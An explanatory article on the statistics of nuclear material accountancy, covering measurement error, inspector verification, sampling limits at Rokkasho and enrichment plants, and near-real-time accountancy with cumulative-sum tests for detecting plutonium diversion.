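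These percentages apply only if the operator reports its figures honestly. Inspectors must also allow for false figures, so Reardon and colleagues calculated the chance of detection when inspectors check the figures with their own measurements. That chance depended mostly on how accurately inspectors could measure the product. The table gives the results for the smaller stock.

| What inspectors measure | Error of the measurement | 200 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 600 tonnes |
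|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished fuel assemblies | 1% | 32% | 9% | 6% |
| Sealed rods | 0.5% | 67% | 19% | 11% |
| Pellets before loading | 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 27% |
| Pellets before loading | 0.05% | 91% | 54% | 28% |
| Pellets, with better scrap measurement | 0.05%, and 0.5% for scrap | 92% | 59% | 32% |

Checking finished assemblies would be best in principle, because the operator could not easily alter them afterwards. But no suitable instrument existed in 1981, and the 1% in the table was an optimistic guess for one under development. Even with that accuracy, inspectors at the largest plant would be about as likely to raise an alarm when nothing was missing as when an SQ was.

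Inspectors can measure pellets much more accurately, but someone could replace the pellets after the check. Random sampling is suited to detecting this kind of theft because it would affect many rods. Each rod holds about 2.9 kg of uranium, so a thief who wanted 2,500 kg would have to replace the entire contents of 862 rods. The largest plant makes roughly 205,000 rods a year. By the standard sample-size formula, inspectors who scanned 711 of those would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one altered rod. However, they would need access to the rods throughout the year, since the plant turns them into assemblies within weeks.

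A thief could also spread the loss over all the pellets. If someone removed 75 kg of uranium-235 at the start of the process and made up the weight with natural uranium, the enrichment of a year's production would fall from 3.00% to 2.96% in the 200-tonne plant, and only to 2.99% in the 600-tonne plant. Reardon's group thought that instruments that scan sealed rods probably could not detect even the larger change.

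### Scrap and waste

Halving the error on pellets from 0.1% to 0.05% made little difference because errors elsewhere had become more important. Scrap was one of the main sources. It is a mixture of rejected pellets, powder and other leftovers, so a small sample may not represent the whole container. Scrap had a systematic error of about 1.6% in the study, compared with 0.13% for pellets, including weighing. One tonne of scrap therefore adds about as much systematic uncertainty as 12 tonnes of pellets. Waste is even harder to measure, with a systematic error of 5.6%, but it contains much less uranium.

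Scrap matters most when it accumulates. At the 400-tonne plant, raising the scrap stock from about a third of annual throughput to four-fifths cut the detection probability for pellet checks from 50% to 32%. When inspectors could measure scrap to 1%, the probability fell from 54% to 41%. Reardon and colleagues recommended that operators recover the uranium in scrap promptly, or dissolve the scrap so that a sample would be representative. They suspected that overstating the contents of scrap and waste barrels was the easiest way to cover up a theft.

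Plutonium scrap caused a long dispute at Tokai-mura in Japan, where decades of work on mixed plutonium and uranium fuel had left a large stock. According to Lyman, press reports in the 1990s put it at 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of the scrap contained moisture and other impurities that disturbed the radiation measurements, causing errors of 10–50%, compared with an international standard of 4%. Even a 10% error on 150 kg is 15 kg, so a loss would have to reach about 49 kg, or six SQs, before inspectors could reliably detect it. The IAEA wanted the operator to purify the scrap so that chemical analysis would work. The two sides did not reach a formal agreement until 1998, when they settled on a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform.

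### Why measuring everything does not help

In the plutonium store, checking more cans reduced the risk of missing the tampered ones. The uncertainty in MUF can't be reduced by measuring more batches, because the operator normally measures every batch that enters the balance. Sigma-MUF is the uncertainty that remains after all those measurements. Repeating them would reduce only the random part, as with the D statistic.

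Reardon and colleagues found the same limit for inspectors. At the 600-tonne plant, with pellet checks and scrap measured to 1%, the full plan called for 144 precise measurements and gave a 28.5% chance of detection. Cutting the number of measurements to 49 lowered that chance only to 25.1%. Even the most demanding plan needed only 61% of the maximum inspection days allowed under the safeguards agreement, so inspection time was not the obstacle either.

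McSween, Johnston and colleagues had predicted this in *Improved Material Accounting for Plutonium Processing Facilities* (1975), written for the US nuclear regulator. Plants then tended to hold large stocks that moved little, while the commercial plants expected in the 1980s would have high throughput. McSween and colleagues concluded that systematic errors would be the main limit in those commercial plants and recommended work on reducing calibration error.

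More frequent calibration helps if each calibration has an independent error. If Miller's 1% error changed independently every month, the twelve monthly errors would partly cancel, and sigma-MUF would fall from 75 kg to about 22 kg. The detectable loss would still be 71 kg, or nearly nine SQs. Errors in the reference material used for every calibration would not cancel. Using two different methods at the same measuring point can reduce such errors if the two methods do not depend on the same reference.

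An operator can also keep less material in the area covered by the balance. Hakkila and colleagues modelled a tank store holding 9.9 tonnes of plutonium in solution, where a one-week balance had a 26% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. The chance rose to 81% with 3 tonnes in the store and to 99% with 1 tonne. However, a plant cannot reduce its throughput without producing less.

### Losses left visible and losses covered up

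If a thief leaves the loss in MUF, all the records can be true, and an inspector who remeasures any item will find what the operator declared. The thief can instead falsify records to make the balance close, for example by understating receipts or overstating shipments, waste or the ending inventory. MUF then looks normal, and inspectors have to rely on the D statistic.

For the whole balance, inspectors add the D values of all the strata in beginning inventory and receipts, subtract those in shipments and ending inventory, and then subtract the result from MUF. The IAEA's manual shows why, using the plant that starts with 1,000 units and has 100 stolen. For simplicity, inspectors in this example check everything and no measurement has any error.

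| What the operator reports | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ending inventory overstated by 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Shipments overstated by 20 and ending inventory by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Beginning inventory understated by 100 and ending inventory by 40 | 40 | −60 | 100 |

MUF minus D is the inspector's estimate of the missing amount, after correcting the operator's figures. It equals the full loss in every row, however the thief divides the loss between MUF and false records.

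The correction also removes the operator's systematic errors, which affect MUF and D equally. In their place come the inspector's errors, along with any systematic error that both parties share. When there are no shared errors, the variance is

Var(MUF − D) = Var(D) − Var(MUF)

Shared errors add twice their own variance to the right-hand side. Even measuring every item would not remove the systematic error of the inspector's instruments, so this statistic has the same kind of limit as MUF.

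Whether MUF minus D is more precise than MUF depends on the inspector's equipment. In the manual's example of a low-enriched uranium plant, the standard deviation was 212 kg of uranium for MUF and 202 kg for MUF minus D. In its example of a plant making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, the standard deviation was 3.3 kg of plutonium for MUF and 4.6 kg for MUF minus D.

For the second plant, a test of MUF alone would detect a loss of 8 kg about 79% of the time, provided that the operator's records were true. A thief who falsified them could reduce MUF to zero and escape that test. MUF minus D has a 54% chance of detecting the loss, whether or not the records are true. (These percentages are original calculations with a 5% false alarm probability.)

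Inspectors could test MUF and D separately, but the thief could then leave half the loss in MUF and hide the other half with false records. If inspectors set each test's false alarm probability at 2.5%, the tests together would detect this theft at most 35% of the time. The manual gives this as a reason to prefer the combined statistic, and cites a general proof that it has a higher detection probability than the two separate tests.

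Using a related test, Hakkila and colleagues estimated how much the chance of detection falls when inspectors have to allow for false data. For 8 kg taken within a week, it fell from 97% to 94% in the separation area, from 64% to 56% where the plant cuts up and dissolves spent fuel, and from 26% to 21% in the plutonium store. These estimates assume that inspectors' instruments are as accurate as the operator's, and less accurate instruments would lower the chance of detection further.

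Neither MUF nor D covers material that the operator never declares. If a delivery contains more plutonium than the operator records, and someone removes the surplus before inspectors can measure it, the plant's own balance still closes. Inspectors then have to compare the amount the sender reports shipping with the amount the operator reports receiving. They also need a chance to measure the material before it moves on.

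## Why can a plant that runs continuously not be sampled like a store?

The sample-size formula starts from N, the number of items in a stratum. In the store of 2,000 cans, the inspector had a list, could pick numbers from it at random, and could expect can 1,417 to be on its shelf an hour later with the same powder in it. An inspector can do none of this in a reprocessing plant while it is running, because most of the plutonium is in solution and moving between tanks, columns and pipes.

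The contents of a tank can move and mix, so they are not a fixed item as a can is. If one tank is 2 kg short and the operator pumps its contents into another, the shortage spreads through the mixed solution, and by the afternoon the first tank may hold something else. An inspector who samples the tanks one after another will miss any solution that moves from an unsampled tank into one already sampled, and will count solution twice if it moves the other way.

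*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) calls Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan, the largest challenge the IAEA had faced. Its operator expects to get 3.2 tonnes of plutonium from 400 tonnes of fuel, or about one SQ per tonne of fuel (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). If the plant ran at full capacity for 200 to 250 days a year, the schedule intended for Barnwell, three or four SQs would pass through it on each of those days.

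### From spent fuel to powder

*Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) describes the process at Rokkasho. Machines chop the fuel assemblies into short pieces, and hot nitric acid dissolves the fuel out of its metal cladding. A centrifuge removes solid particles, and the solution collects in the input accountability tank. It then flows through extraction columns against an organic solvent, which picks up the uranium and plutonium and leaves the radioactive waste behind. Further cycles separate the plutonium from the uranium. Evaporators concentrate the plutonium solution, and the operator measures it in an output accountability tank. Finally, the operator mixes in uranium solution and heats the mixture to make an oxide powder that is about half plutonium.

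| Stage | What inspectors can count or sample | What they can only estimate | Hold-up and waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel store | Whole assemblies | Plutonium in each assembly | None |
| Shearing and dissolution | Drums of chopped cladding | Plutonium left in the cladding | Cladding, undissolved particles |
| Input accountability tank | Volume and concentration of each batch | Plutonium in any remaining particles | Residue in the tank |
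| Extraction columns | Nothing that represents the whole column | Contents, from a model | Liquid waste |
| Tanks between stages | Volume at any time, concentration by sample | Concentration between samples | Solution in connecting pipes |
| Evaporator | Nothing that represents the whole vessel | Contents, from a model | Residue in the vessel |
| Output accountability tank | Volume and concentration of each batch | Very little | Residue in the tank |
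| Conversion to powder | Filled cans | Powder in gloveboxes, from neutron readings | Powder stuck in equipment |
| Product store | Sealed canisters | Very little | None |

Ordinary random sampling works at the end of the process. At Rokkasho, for example, the operator stores the uranium product in bottles. Once enough bottles have accumulated, an inspector picks some at random, and the operator brings them out to be weighed and measured for enrichment.

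Inspectors can count the assemblies at the start of the process, but the figure for the plutonium inside comes from the reactor operator's calculations. The first accurate measurement is made in the input accountability tank. Instruments push air through tubes that dip into the solution, and the pressure needed shows the depth and density of the liquid. The Japanese built and studied an exact copy of this tank before installing the real one. During commissioning, however, protective sheaths around the tubes trapped air bubbles and distorted the pressure readings, and the plant operator had to cut the sheaths away.

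Some plutonium never reaches the tank because it stays on the chopped cladding. Inspectors estimate that amount by counting neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, and applying the ratio of plutonium to curium found in the dissolved fuel. Ehinger and Johnson report continuing debate over whether the ratio is the same in the undissolved material.

Other plutonium passes through the tank without being measured. At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, the operator filtered its samples before analysis, so the results left out undissolved fuel particles. Those particles later went into the high-level waste and added to the plant's MUF. The amounts were very small, but nobody could quantify them.

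According to Bean's *Aqueous Processing Material Accountability Instrumentation* (2007), an operator normally makes no accountability measurements between the input tank and the oxide powder. Simple radiation detectors follow the material's movement between those points. Rokkasho takes more measurements, including at the output tank, and its instruments continuously record the level and density of solution in 92 vessels. Johnson and Ehinger's *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (2010) points out that these instruments do not show how much plutonium each litre contains. To measure that, someone has to draw a sample and analyse it.

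A sample would not be enough to determine what the columns and the plutonium evaporator contain. Concentrations differ from one part of a column to another and change with the flow, so the operator calculates the contents from a model of the process. Rokkasho's operator built scale models of a column and the evaporator to develop and check these calculations. No equivalent solution exists for pipes, so Johnson and Ehinger recommend designing plants with fewer of them.

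### The cut-off time and the unmeasurable inventory

To close a balance on a running plant, the operator chooses a cut-off time and declares what every tank, column and pipe held at that moment. Using a single moment prevents double counting on paper, but inspectors still have to verify the figures before the material moves on. At Tokai, the smaller Japanese reprocessing plant where the IAEA developed many of its methods, the operator struggled to collect all the figures for one moment, and the inspectors had only a limited time to check them.

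The declaration always includes some material that nobody can measure directly while the plant runs, called unmeasurable inventory. This is the hold-up and solution in pipes, pumps, separators, evaporators and similar equipment. The operator estimates it from flow rates and the plant's design, or infers it from measurements in connected vessels. The amount depends on how the plant is running, so one estimate is not enough.

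Suppose this equipment holds 40 kg of plutonium at two successive cut-off times, and the model's estimate is 10% too high both times. The two 4 kg errors cancel, because MUF subtracts the ending inventory from the beginning inventory. But if the plant is running differently the second time and the estimate is then 10% too low, the balance shows 8 kg of plutonium missing even though none is missing.

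The practical remedy, which is the rule at both Tokai and Rokkasho, is to set the cut-off for a time when as much of the plutonium as possible is in calibrated tanks rather than in the equipment between them. This reduces the error, but the operator then knows roughly when the check will come, so inspectors lose some of the surprise that random sampling relies on.

### Too many tanks to sample at once

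Rokkasho's operator controls hundreds of vessels, of which the IAEA judged slightly fewer than 100 to be relevant to safeguards. The standard formula shows how large a random sample of them would have to be. Treat the 92 monitored vessels as one stratum, and suppose that the operator has falsified the figures for just a few of them to hide a missing 8 kg. The table gives the number of vessels that inspectors would have to sample, assuming that they recognise any false figure they check. (These are original calculations.)

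| Vessels with false figures | Sample for 50% | Sample for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 88 |
| 2 | 27 | 72 |
| 4 | 15 | 49 |

In a store, an inspector could spread 88 checks over several days. Here, the samples all have to represent the same moment.

The plant's sampling system cannot do this. The operator owns it, and the inspectors share it. Solution from the vessels goes to 23 remotely operated sampling benches, each serving up to 24 vessels. A needle draws the solution into a small vial, and pneumatic tubes carry the vial to the laboratory at 20 metres a second. The IAEA added its own detectors along the tubes to confirm that each vial came from the right bench and that nobody had swapped it.

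Ehinger and Johnson rate this system far above any earlier one, but it can sample only a limited number of vessels at once. They conclude that inspectors could not take a statistically adequate number of random samples at the monthly cut-off time. The operator planned and simulated the procedure extensively without solving the problem. Each round of sampling must also be scheduled well in advance, which makes short-notice random checks difficult.

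The IAEA therefore replaced one large monthly check with smaller ones about every ten days, each needing fewer samples. How much this helps depends on how long a thief has to keep up the deception. If each small check had a 30% chance of exposing a false figure, and the thief had to maintain that figure through three independent checks, the total chance of exposure would be 66%. A thief who needed the false figure for only a few days might face at most one check. More frequent checks also let the operator and the IAEA close balances more often, which is the basis of near-real-time accountancy (NRTA).

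Random selection can still work in a flowing plant if inspectors sample events instead of items. Durst and colleagues proposed that inspectors verify randomly selected operations at short notice, instead of making a scheduled check on every major transfer of plutonium. The operator would have to declare its main activities in advance, which would give inspectors a fixed list to sample from, since flowing solution has no separate items to list. This method would test whether individual transfers took place as declared, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the contents of the columns and pipes.

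### Still under construction

The evidence on Rokkasho's sampling limits comes from its design, commissioning and test runs, because the plant has never entered commercial operation. Construction began in 1993, with completion planned for 1997. Test operations started in 2006 but stopped for about three and a half years because of trouble with the furnace that turns liquid waste into glass. By May 2026, the operator had postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). Much of the recent delay comes from a review under the stricter safety standards Japan introduced after the Fukushima accident.

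The official deadline was then the end of March 2027. Kansai Electric, one of Japan's large power companies, repeated it in June in its *Report to Fukui Prefecture on Progress with the Spent Fuel Road Map* (2026). The governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, had already said that completion "will definitely be delayed" again. In September, a *Japan Times* article, reposted on nuclear-news as *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), described completion as "repeatedly postponed".

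Under the operator's January 2026 plan, the plant would process its first 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027 and reach 400 tonnes a year, half its design capacity, in fiscal 2030. Even if the plant keeps to this schedule, nobody will be able to judge the ten-day checks at full throughput for years.

### Why not stop the plant?

A plant can be sampled more like a store if it stops. The operator flushes the columns and pipes, collects the solution in calibrated tanks and leaves it there until inspectors have finished. This was easy at early commercial plants because they worked in short campaigns. West Valley, in New York, had to report to its customer on the material at the end of each campaign, as a basis for payment. Plants built for continuous operation don't have these regular breaks, so their inventories are harder to take.

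A full shutdown and clean-out takes about a week, and operators normally do it once a year. If someone removed 8 kg soon after one clean-out, the next would come almost a year later, long after the one-month detection goal for separated plutonium. Cleaning out every month would meet that goal, but it would stop the plant for about twelve weeks a year, plus the time needed to restart it and return it to steady conditions.

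A clean-out also removes only some of the uncertainty in the balance. Flushing moves plutonium out of places where nobody can measure it, but some hold-up remains, and the flushed plutonium can end up in dilute solutions, which are harder to measure accurately than concentrated ones. A clean-out improves only the two inventory terms of the balance, so the errors in a year's receipts and shipments stay in sigma-MUF.

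### Gas in an enrichment plant

A gas centrifuge enrichment plant also handles both separate items and a flow of material. Uranium hexafluoride arrives as a solid in steel cylinders. The operator heats a cylinder until the compound turns to gas, which then flows through cascades (groups of centrifuges connected by pipes). The cascades split the gas into an enriched stream and a depleted one, and both solidify again in other cylinders.

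Inspectors can treat the full cylinders as strata, as in the plant that Bevill and colleagues modelled. They weigh a random selection, measure the enrichment through the steel with a gamma-ray detector, and send a few samples for analysis. They cannot sample the gas in the cascades this way, because it is constantly moving and its enrichment differs from one stage to the next.

The cascades contain little gas because they work at very low pressure, so the unmeasured amount adds little error to the balance. The greater concern is that the operator could produce highly enriched uranium between inspections by feeding enriched uranium back into the cascades or reconnecting the pipes. If the feed came from an undeclared cylinder, every declared cylinder would still match its record, so inspectors would find nothing wrong even if they checked all of them perfectly.

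For this reason, the IAEA also uses instruments on the pipes that carry gas to and from the cascades. An on-line enrichment monitor counts gamma rays from uranium-235, while sensors measure the gas's pressure and temperature to determine the total uranium in the pipe. Dividing the amount of uranium-235 by the total gives a continuous measurement of enrichment. Uranium deposits on the pipe wall also emit gamma rays, so the calculation has to subtract those. The IAEA installed monitors of this type at Iran's Natanz plant in January 2016.

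An enrichment monitor does not measure how much gas has passed, but inspectors can get that figure from load cells. These are scales under the connected cylinders that record how fast the feed cylinders empty and the others fill. Gas sent through a hidden bypass pipe would avoid both instruments, so inspectors also visit the cascade halls at short notice to look for changes in the piping, and wipe surfaces to collect any particles of highly enriched uranium.

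## How does near-real-time accountancy work, and what can it detect?

Near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) replaces the single yearly balance with many short ones, which the operator closes while the plant keeps running. A large theft then stands out against the measurement error of a few days instead of a whole year. The inspector also gets a series of MUF values and can look for patterns that no single balance would show.

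### Closing a balance while the plant runs

At each cut-off time, the operator measures the plutonium in the process tanks and estimates the unmeasurable inventory in the equipment between them. For period number k, the MUF formula becomes

MUF_k = I_(k−1) + R_k − S_k − I_k

where I_k is the inventory that closes the period and opens the next one. The cycle repeats every few days or weeks. After each balance, the inspector applies a statistical test to the whole series so far.

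An international workshop at Karlsruhe, in Germany, studied from 1980 to 1982 whether a large plant could do this with existing instruments. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) describes the workshop's model plant, which reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year containing about 10 tonnes of plutonium. While running, the plant holds about 555 kg of plutonium, 525 kg of it in about 25 tanks. The workshop concluded that NRTA needed no new kind of instrument, because operators can measure tanks with the methods they already use to run a plant. It recommended that measuring a tank should take less time than the solution spends there, roughly 8 to 24 hours. Inspectors could then, in principle, check the figure before the solution moved on.

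The other 30 kg is in the columns, an evaporator and similar equipment. The workshop assumed that this amount either stayed constant or varied by up to 10% (3 kg). It also developed three mathematical models of the extraction columns, which hold 12 kg. In these models, a 10% increase in the flow or concentration of the incoming solution changed the columns' contents roughly in proportion, so an operator who records the flows could correct for such changes. But the models assume fairly steady operation and leave out effects such as temperature, and nobody had yet tested them thoroughly against a working plant. If the contents fluctuate more than the workshop assumed, NRTA will detect less.

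### What a single balance can show

The plant in Miller's calculation handles 7,500 kg of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error. If the operator closed 50 balances a year, about 150 kg would flow through in each period, with an error of 1.5 kg. By the 3.29-sigma rule, inspectors could then detect an abrupt loss of 4.9 kg with 95% probability, compared with 246 kg for the annual balance.

That figure ignores the plutonium inside the plant. If the process holds 300 kg and the operator can measure it to within 1%, each inventory has an error of 3 kg. Every balance contains two inventories, so

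σ_MUF = √(1.5² + 3² + 3²) = 4.5 kg

and the detectable loss triples to about 15 kg, or nearly two SQs. The table shows how it depends on the inventory and on the length of the period. (All figures for this example plant, here and below, are original calculations. They assume that the errors of successive inventories are independent.)

| Case | Standard deviation of one balance | Abrupt loss detectable with 95% probability |
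|---|---|---|
| 50 balances a year, inventory error ignored | 1.5 kg | 4.9 kg |
| 50 balances, 300 kg in process | 4.5 kg | 15 kg |
| 250 balances, 300 kg in process | 4.3 kg | 14 kg |
| 50 balances, 100 kg in process | 2.1 kg | 6.8 kg |

Closing a balance every working day instead of every week barely helps, because the measurement errors in the opening and closing inventories remain however little material has flowed through. Keeping less plutonium in the process helps much more.

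Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy* (Annibal, 1990) gives the example of an alarm threshold of two standard deviations in either direction. The false alarm probability is about 5% for one balance, but the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent balances is 60%. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations brings that chance back to 5%. In the example plant, keeping the false alarm probability at 5% for the whole year means raising the threshold from 1.645 to about 3.1 standard deviations, which increases the detectable abrupt loss from 15 kg to about 21 kg.

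### Why neighbouring balances are linked

Suppose the operator measures an inventory as 3 kg higher than it really is. MUF will be 3 kg too low for the period that ends with this inventory and 3 kg too high for the next period, which begins with it. Neighbouring MUF values are therefore negatively correlated, and their covariance is minus the variance of the inventory measurement they share. In the example plant, the correlation is −9/20.25, or −0.44. According to Annibal, the correlation generally lies between 0, where flow errors dominate, and −0.5, where inventory errors dominate.

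Inspectors can use this link to reduce the error. In 1958 the statistician K. B. Stewart worked out the best estimate of the inventory at the start of a period. The operator has a measured value, but also a book value, calculated from the previous inventory and the flows since then. A weighted average of the two is more accurate than either, provided that the more reliable value gets the greater weight. Using this average as the opening inventory turns each MUF into a MUF residual:

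MUFR_k = MUF_k + c_k × MUFR_(k−1)

The weight c_k is the variance of the shared inventory divided by the variance of the previous residual. For the second balance of the example plant, it is 0.44. If the 3 kg inventory error makes the first MUF −3 kg and the second +3 kg, the second residual is 3 − 0.44 × 3, or about 1.7 kg, so the false signal is smaller than it was in the second MUF.

After a few more balances, the weight settles at about 0.61. By then, the error of the opening inventory has fallen from 3 kg to 1.9 kg, and the standard deviation of a balance from 4.5 kg to 3.8 kg. The smallest abrupt loss that inspectors can reliably detect falls from 21 kg to 18 kg.

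*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) shows that two other derivations lead to the same residuals. In the most general one, the inspector predicts each MUF from all the earlier ones and subtracts the prediction. The remainder is independent of the earlier MUFs, which makes false alarm probabilities much easier to calculate.

The general method also works when balances share flow errors. A calibration error that lasts all year pushes every MUF in the same direction, which makes them positively correlated. In the model plant that Avenhaus and colleagues used, this outweighed the effect of the shared inventories, and the correlation was +0.13 between neighbouring balances and +0.41 between more distant ones.

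To calculate the residuals, the inspector needs the covariance matrix, a table of how uncertain each balance is and how strongly each pair of balances is linked. Burr and Hamada call this matrix the key quantity that determines the probability of detecting a loss (*Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*). Inspectors have to estimate it from limited data. Bonner et al. (2017) used simulation to study how uncertainty about the size of measurement errors affects the detection probability.

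### Adding up small discrepancies

If every residual is slightly high, an inspector who tests them one at a time may never get an alarm. The usual remedy is a cumulative-sum test that E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control. According to *The state of cumulative sum sequential changepoint testing 70 years after Page* (2024), such methods aim to raise an alarm as soon as observations no longer look like the random variation of a normal process.

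The inspector first divides each residual by its standard deviation, which gives a value x_k. The test then keeps a running score that starts at zero:

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + x_k − K)

The test raises an alarm when the score S_k exceeds a limit H. Subtracting the allowance K each time keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. Because the score cannot fall below zero, a long run of low values cannot hide a loss that begins later.

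The table shows an invented run with K = 0.5 and H = 5. These values give a false alarm probability of about 5% over 50 balances. A loss begins in the fifth period.

| Balance | x | Score before the zero limit | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
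| 8 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 (alarm) |

The highest single value is 2.1, below the threshold of 3.1 for testing balances one at a time, so only the cumulative test detects this loss. Inspectors often keep a second score for unusually low values, because an unexplained gain also needs investigating.

The best K depends on the size and speed of the theft. A common rule sets K at half the shift the inspector wants to detect. Annibal mentions values near 0 for a small protracted loss and around 3 for a large abrupt one, and says that using two tests, one with a small K and one with a large K, works well for both kinds of loss. Burr and Hamada (2014) applied a joint cumulative-sum test to residuals from material balances.

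Comparisons between tests can mislead if the tests have different false alarm probabilities. Annibal describes a comparison in which every test ran for an average of 100 balances before a false alarm. A running total of MUF seemed to perform best, but over a campaign of 23 balances it had a 74% chance of raising a false alarm, compared with 21% for a test of the residuals.

The official guidelines were also controversial. In *The Role of Statistics in Nuclear-Materials Accounting*, Speed and Culpin (1986) criticised the criteria and procedures then used to detect diversion and proposed alternatives.

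### The thief who takes a little every week

Suppose someone takes 8 kg from the example plant over a year, 160 g in each of the 50 periods. The natural way to look for such a loss is to add up all the MUF values. Each intermediate inventory appears in that sum once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The sum is therefore the same as the annual balance, which depends only on the first and last inventories and the year's flows.

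If the 50 flow errors are independent, their total is 1.5 × √50, or 10.6 kg. The inspector then has a 19% chance of detecting the loss, or 17% after allowing for the two inventories. If one calibration error affects every flow measurement, the chance is only 6%, as in Miller's case.

An operator who recalibrated every week but closed only one balance a year would get the same improvement from 6% to 19%, so the improvement does not depend on frequent balances.

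A cleverer test of the 50 values might seem able to do better. In 1981 Avenhaus and Jaech proved that none can, if the thief chooses the pattern of removals that suits the test least. Their proof treats the inspection as a game:

- An inspector who tests the sum of all the MUF values has the same chance of detecting a given total loss, whatever its pattern. The thief cannot push the chance below that level.
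- A thief can take an amount from each period in proportion to the covariance between that period's MUF and the sum. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, gives the most powerful test against any known pattern. Against this pattern, the most powerful test is the sum itself, so the inspector cannot raise the chance above that level.

In the example plant with independent flow errors, the thief's best pattern is to take about 690 g in each of the first and last periods and 138 g in each of the other 48. The thief can hide more in the first and last periods because each contains an inventory error that no neighbouring balance cancels. With a 5% false alarm probability, no test has more than a 17% chance of detecting this theft. Page's test with the settings in the table has roughly a 10% chance of detecting a steady theft of 160 g a week.

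The theorem does not cover how soon a loss is detected. Testing the yearly sum gives the highest guaranteed probability of detecting a loss, but the test can only be done at the end of the year, when the state may have had the plutonium for months. Avenhaus and colleagues describe this as a conflict between detecting a loss with high probability and detecting it soon.

One compromise is to test the running total after every balance, with a higher threshold to control false alarms. In the model plant of Avenhaus and colleagues, this lowered the guaranteed detection probability by less than ten percentage points. Annibal reports that T. L. Jones similarly found a carefully designed NRTA system only marginally less likely than traditional accountancy to detect the worst protracted loss, and that it would probably raise the alarm much earlier.

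### When frequent balances add power

The theorem applies to a thief who starts with the first balance and continues through the last. Frequent balances can greatly improve the chance of detecting a thief who starts later or stops early, especially when the same flow measurement errors affect every balance. If the input measurement reads 1% high all year, every balance of the example plant is off by the same 1.5 kg. An inspector can estimate this error from the early balances and subtract it from the later ones.

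If the thief takes nothing in the first 25 periods and everything in the second 25, the inspector can subtract the total MUF of the first half from that of the second. This cancels the shared flow error and leaves only the inventory errors, with a standard deviation of 7.3 kg. The detectable loss falls from 247 kg to 24 kg, and the chance of detecting 8 kg rises from 6% to 29%.

The comparison fails if the theft began on the first day, because a steady loss of 160 g a week then looks exactly like a calibration error of about 0.1%.

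Avenhaus and colleagues simulated both situations in a plant that processes 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. The simulation covered 60 balances of five working days each, with no recalibration. The standard deviation was 4 kg for one balance but 154 kg for the sum of all 60, because most of the flow error was shared across balances. Recalibrating after every balance would have reduced the standard deviation of the sum to about 21 kg. The table compares two of the tests they tried, both with a 5% false alarm probability over the 60 balances. The ranges cover different starting dates.

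| Total loss | When it occurs | Page's test on residuals | Running total of MUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kg | 40 balances in a row | 55–89% | 5–8% |
| 50 kg | 40 balances in a row | 96–99.9% | 6–12% |
| 50 kg | Two blocks of six balances | 99.9% | 6–9% |
| 50 kg | All 60 balances | 5% | 9% |
| 500 kg | All 60 balances | 26% | 90% |

Page's test would almost certainly detect the theft of 50 kg over 40 of the 60 balances. If the thief spread the same amount over all 60, the chance of detection would fall to 5%, the same as the false alarm probability. The test would miss even a steady loss of 500 kg, more than 60 SQs, about three times out of four.

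The timing of the alarms fits this explanation. When the loss came in two blocks, Page's test raised the alarm on average three to four balances after the first block began. When the loss started with the first balance and lasted for 40, the alarm came only after the loss had ended, because the loss had become part of the test's baseline and its end registered as a change.

The Karlsruhe workshop had earlier compared eleven procedures on 24 simulated losses. A test that adds up the residuals had the highest or joint-highest detection probability in every case. In the 12 cases with large shared flow errors, its detection probability was at least 87%, compared with 9–13% for a single test of the total at the end. But every simulated loss lasted only five or ten of the 35 balances, so the workshop never tried the loss pattern that residuals are worst at detecting.

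The workshop also found that shorter balance periods are not always better. The residual test detected the theft of 30 kg over 30 days or less more than 95% of the time. For thefts lasting 40 to 200 days, the detection probability rose from about 25% to 78% as the balance period increased from one day to ten.

### A factor of ten to twenty

*Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method* (Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis, 1985) reports the most favourable published figures. It simulated the same type of plant, with 450 kg of plutonium in process and a balance every ten working days. The simulation covered two years, and all the thefts took place in the second. Page's test detected 17 kg taken in one period, or 28 kg taken evenly over 20 periods, with 95% probability. With an annual balance, the loss would have to exceed 350 kg. Gupta and colleagues describe the overall improvement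 as a factor of 10 to 20.

It also gave earlier warning. A single theft of 25 kg would almost certainly trigger an alarm within three weeks. The probability of an alarm for the slow theft of 28 kg reached 95% only at the end of the year.

These are large gains, but 17 kg is still about two SQs and 28 kg is three and a half. Halving the error at the input tank to 0.5% reduced the figures to roughly 11 kg and 18 kg. For a plant a tenth of the size, they were 1.7 kg and 2.8 kg if the inventory was also a tenth as large, but about 8 kg and 10 kg if the plant kept the full 450 kg in process. K. Ikawa, a Japanese contributor to the Karlsruhe workshop, suggested running a large plant as two parallel lines, each with half the capacity, to make slow thefts easier to detect.

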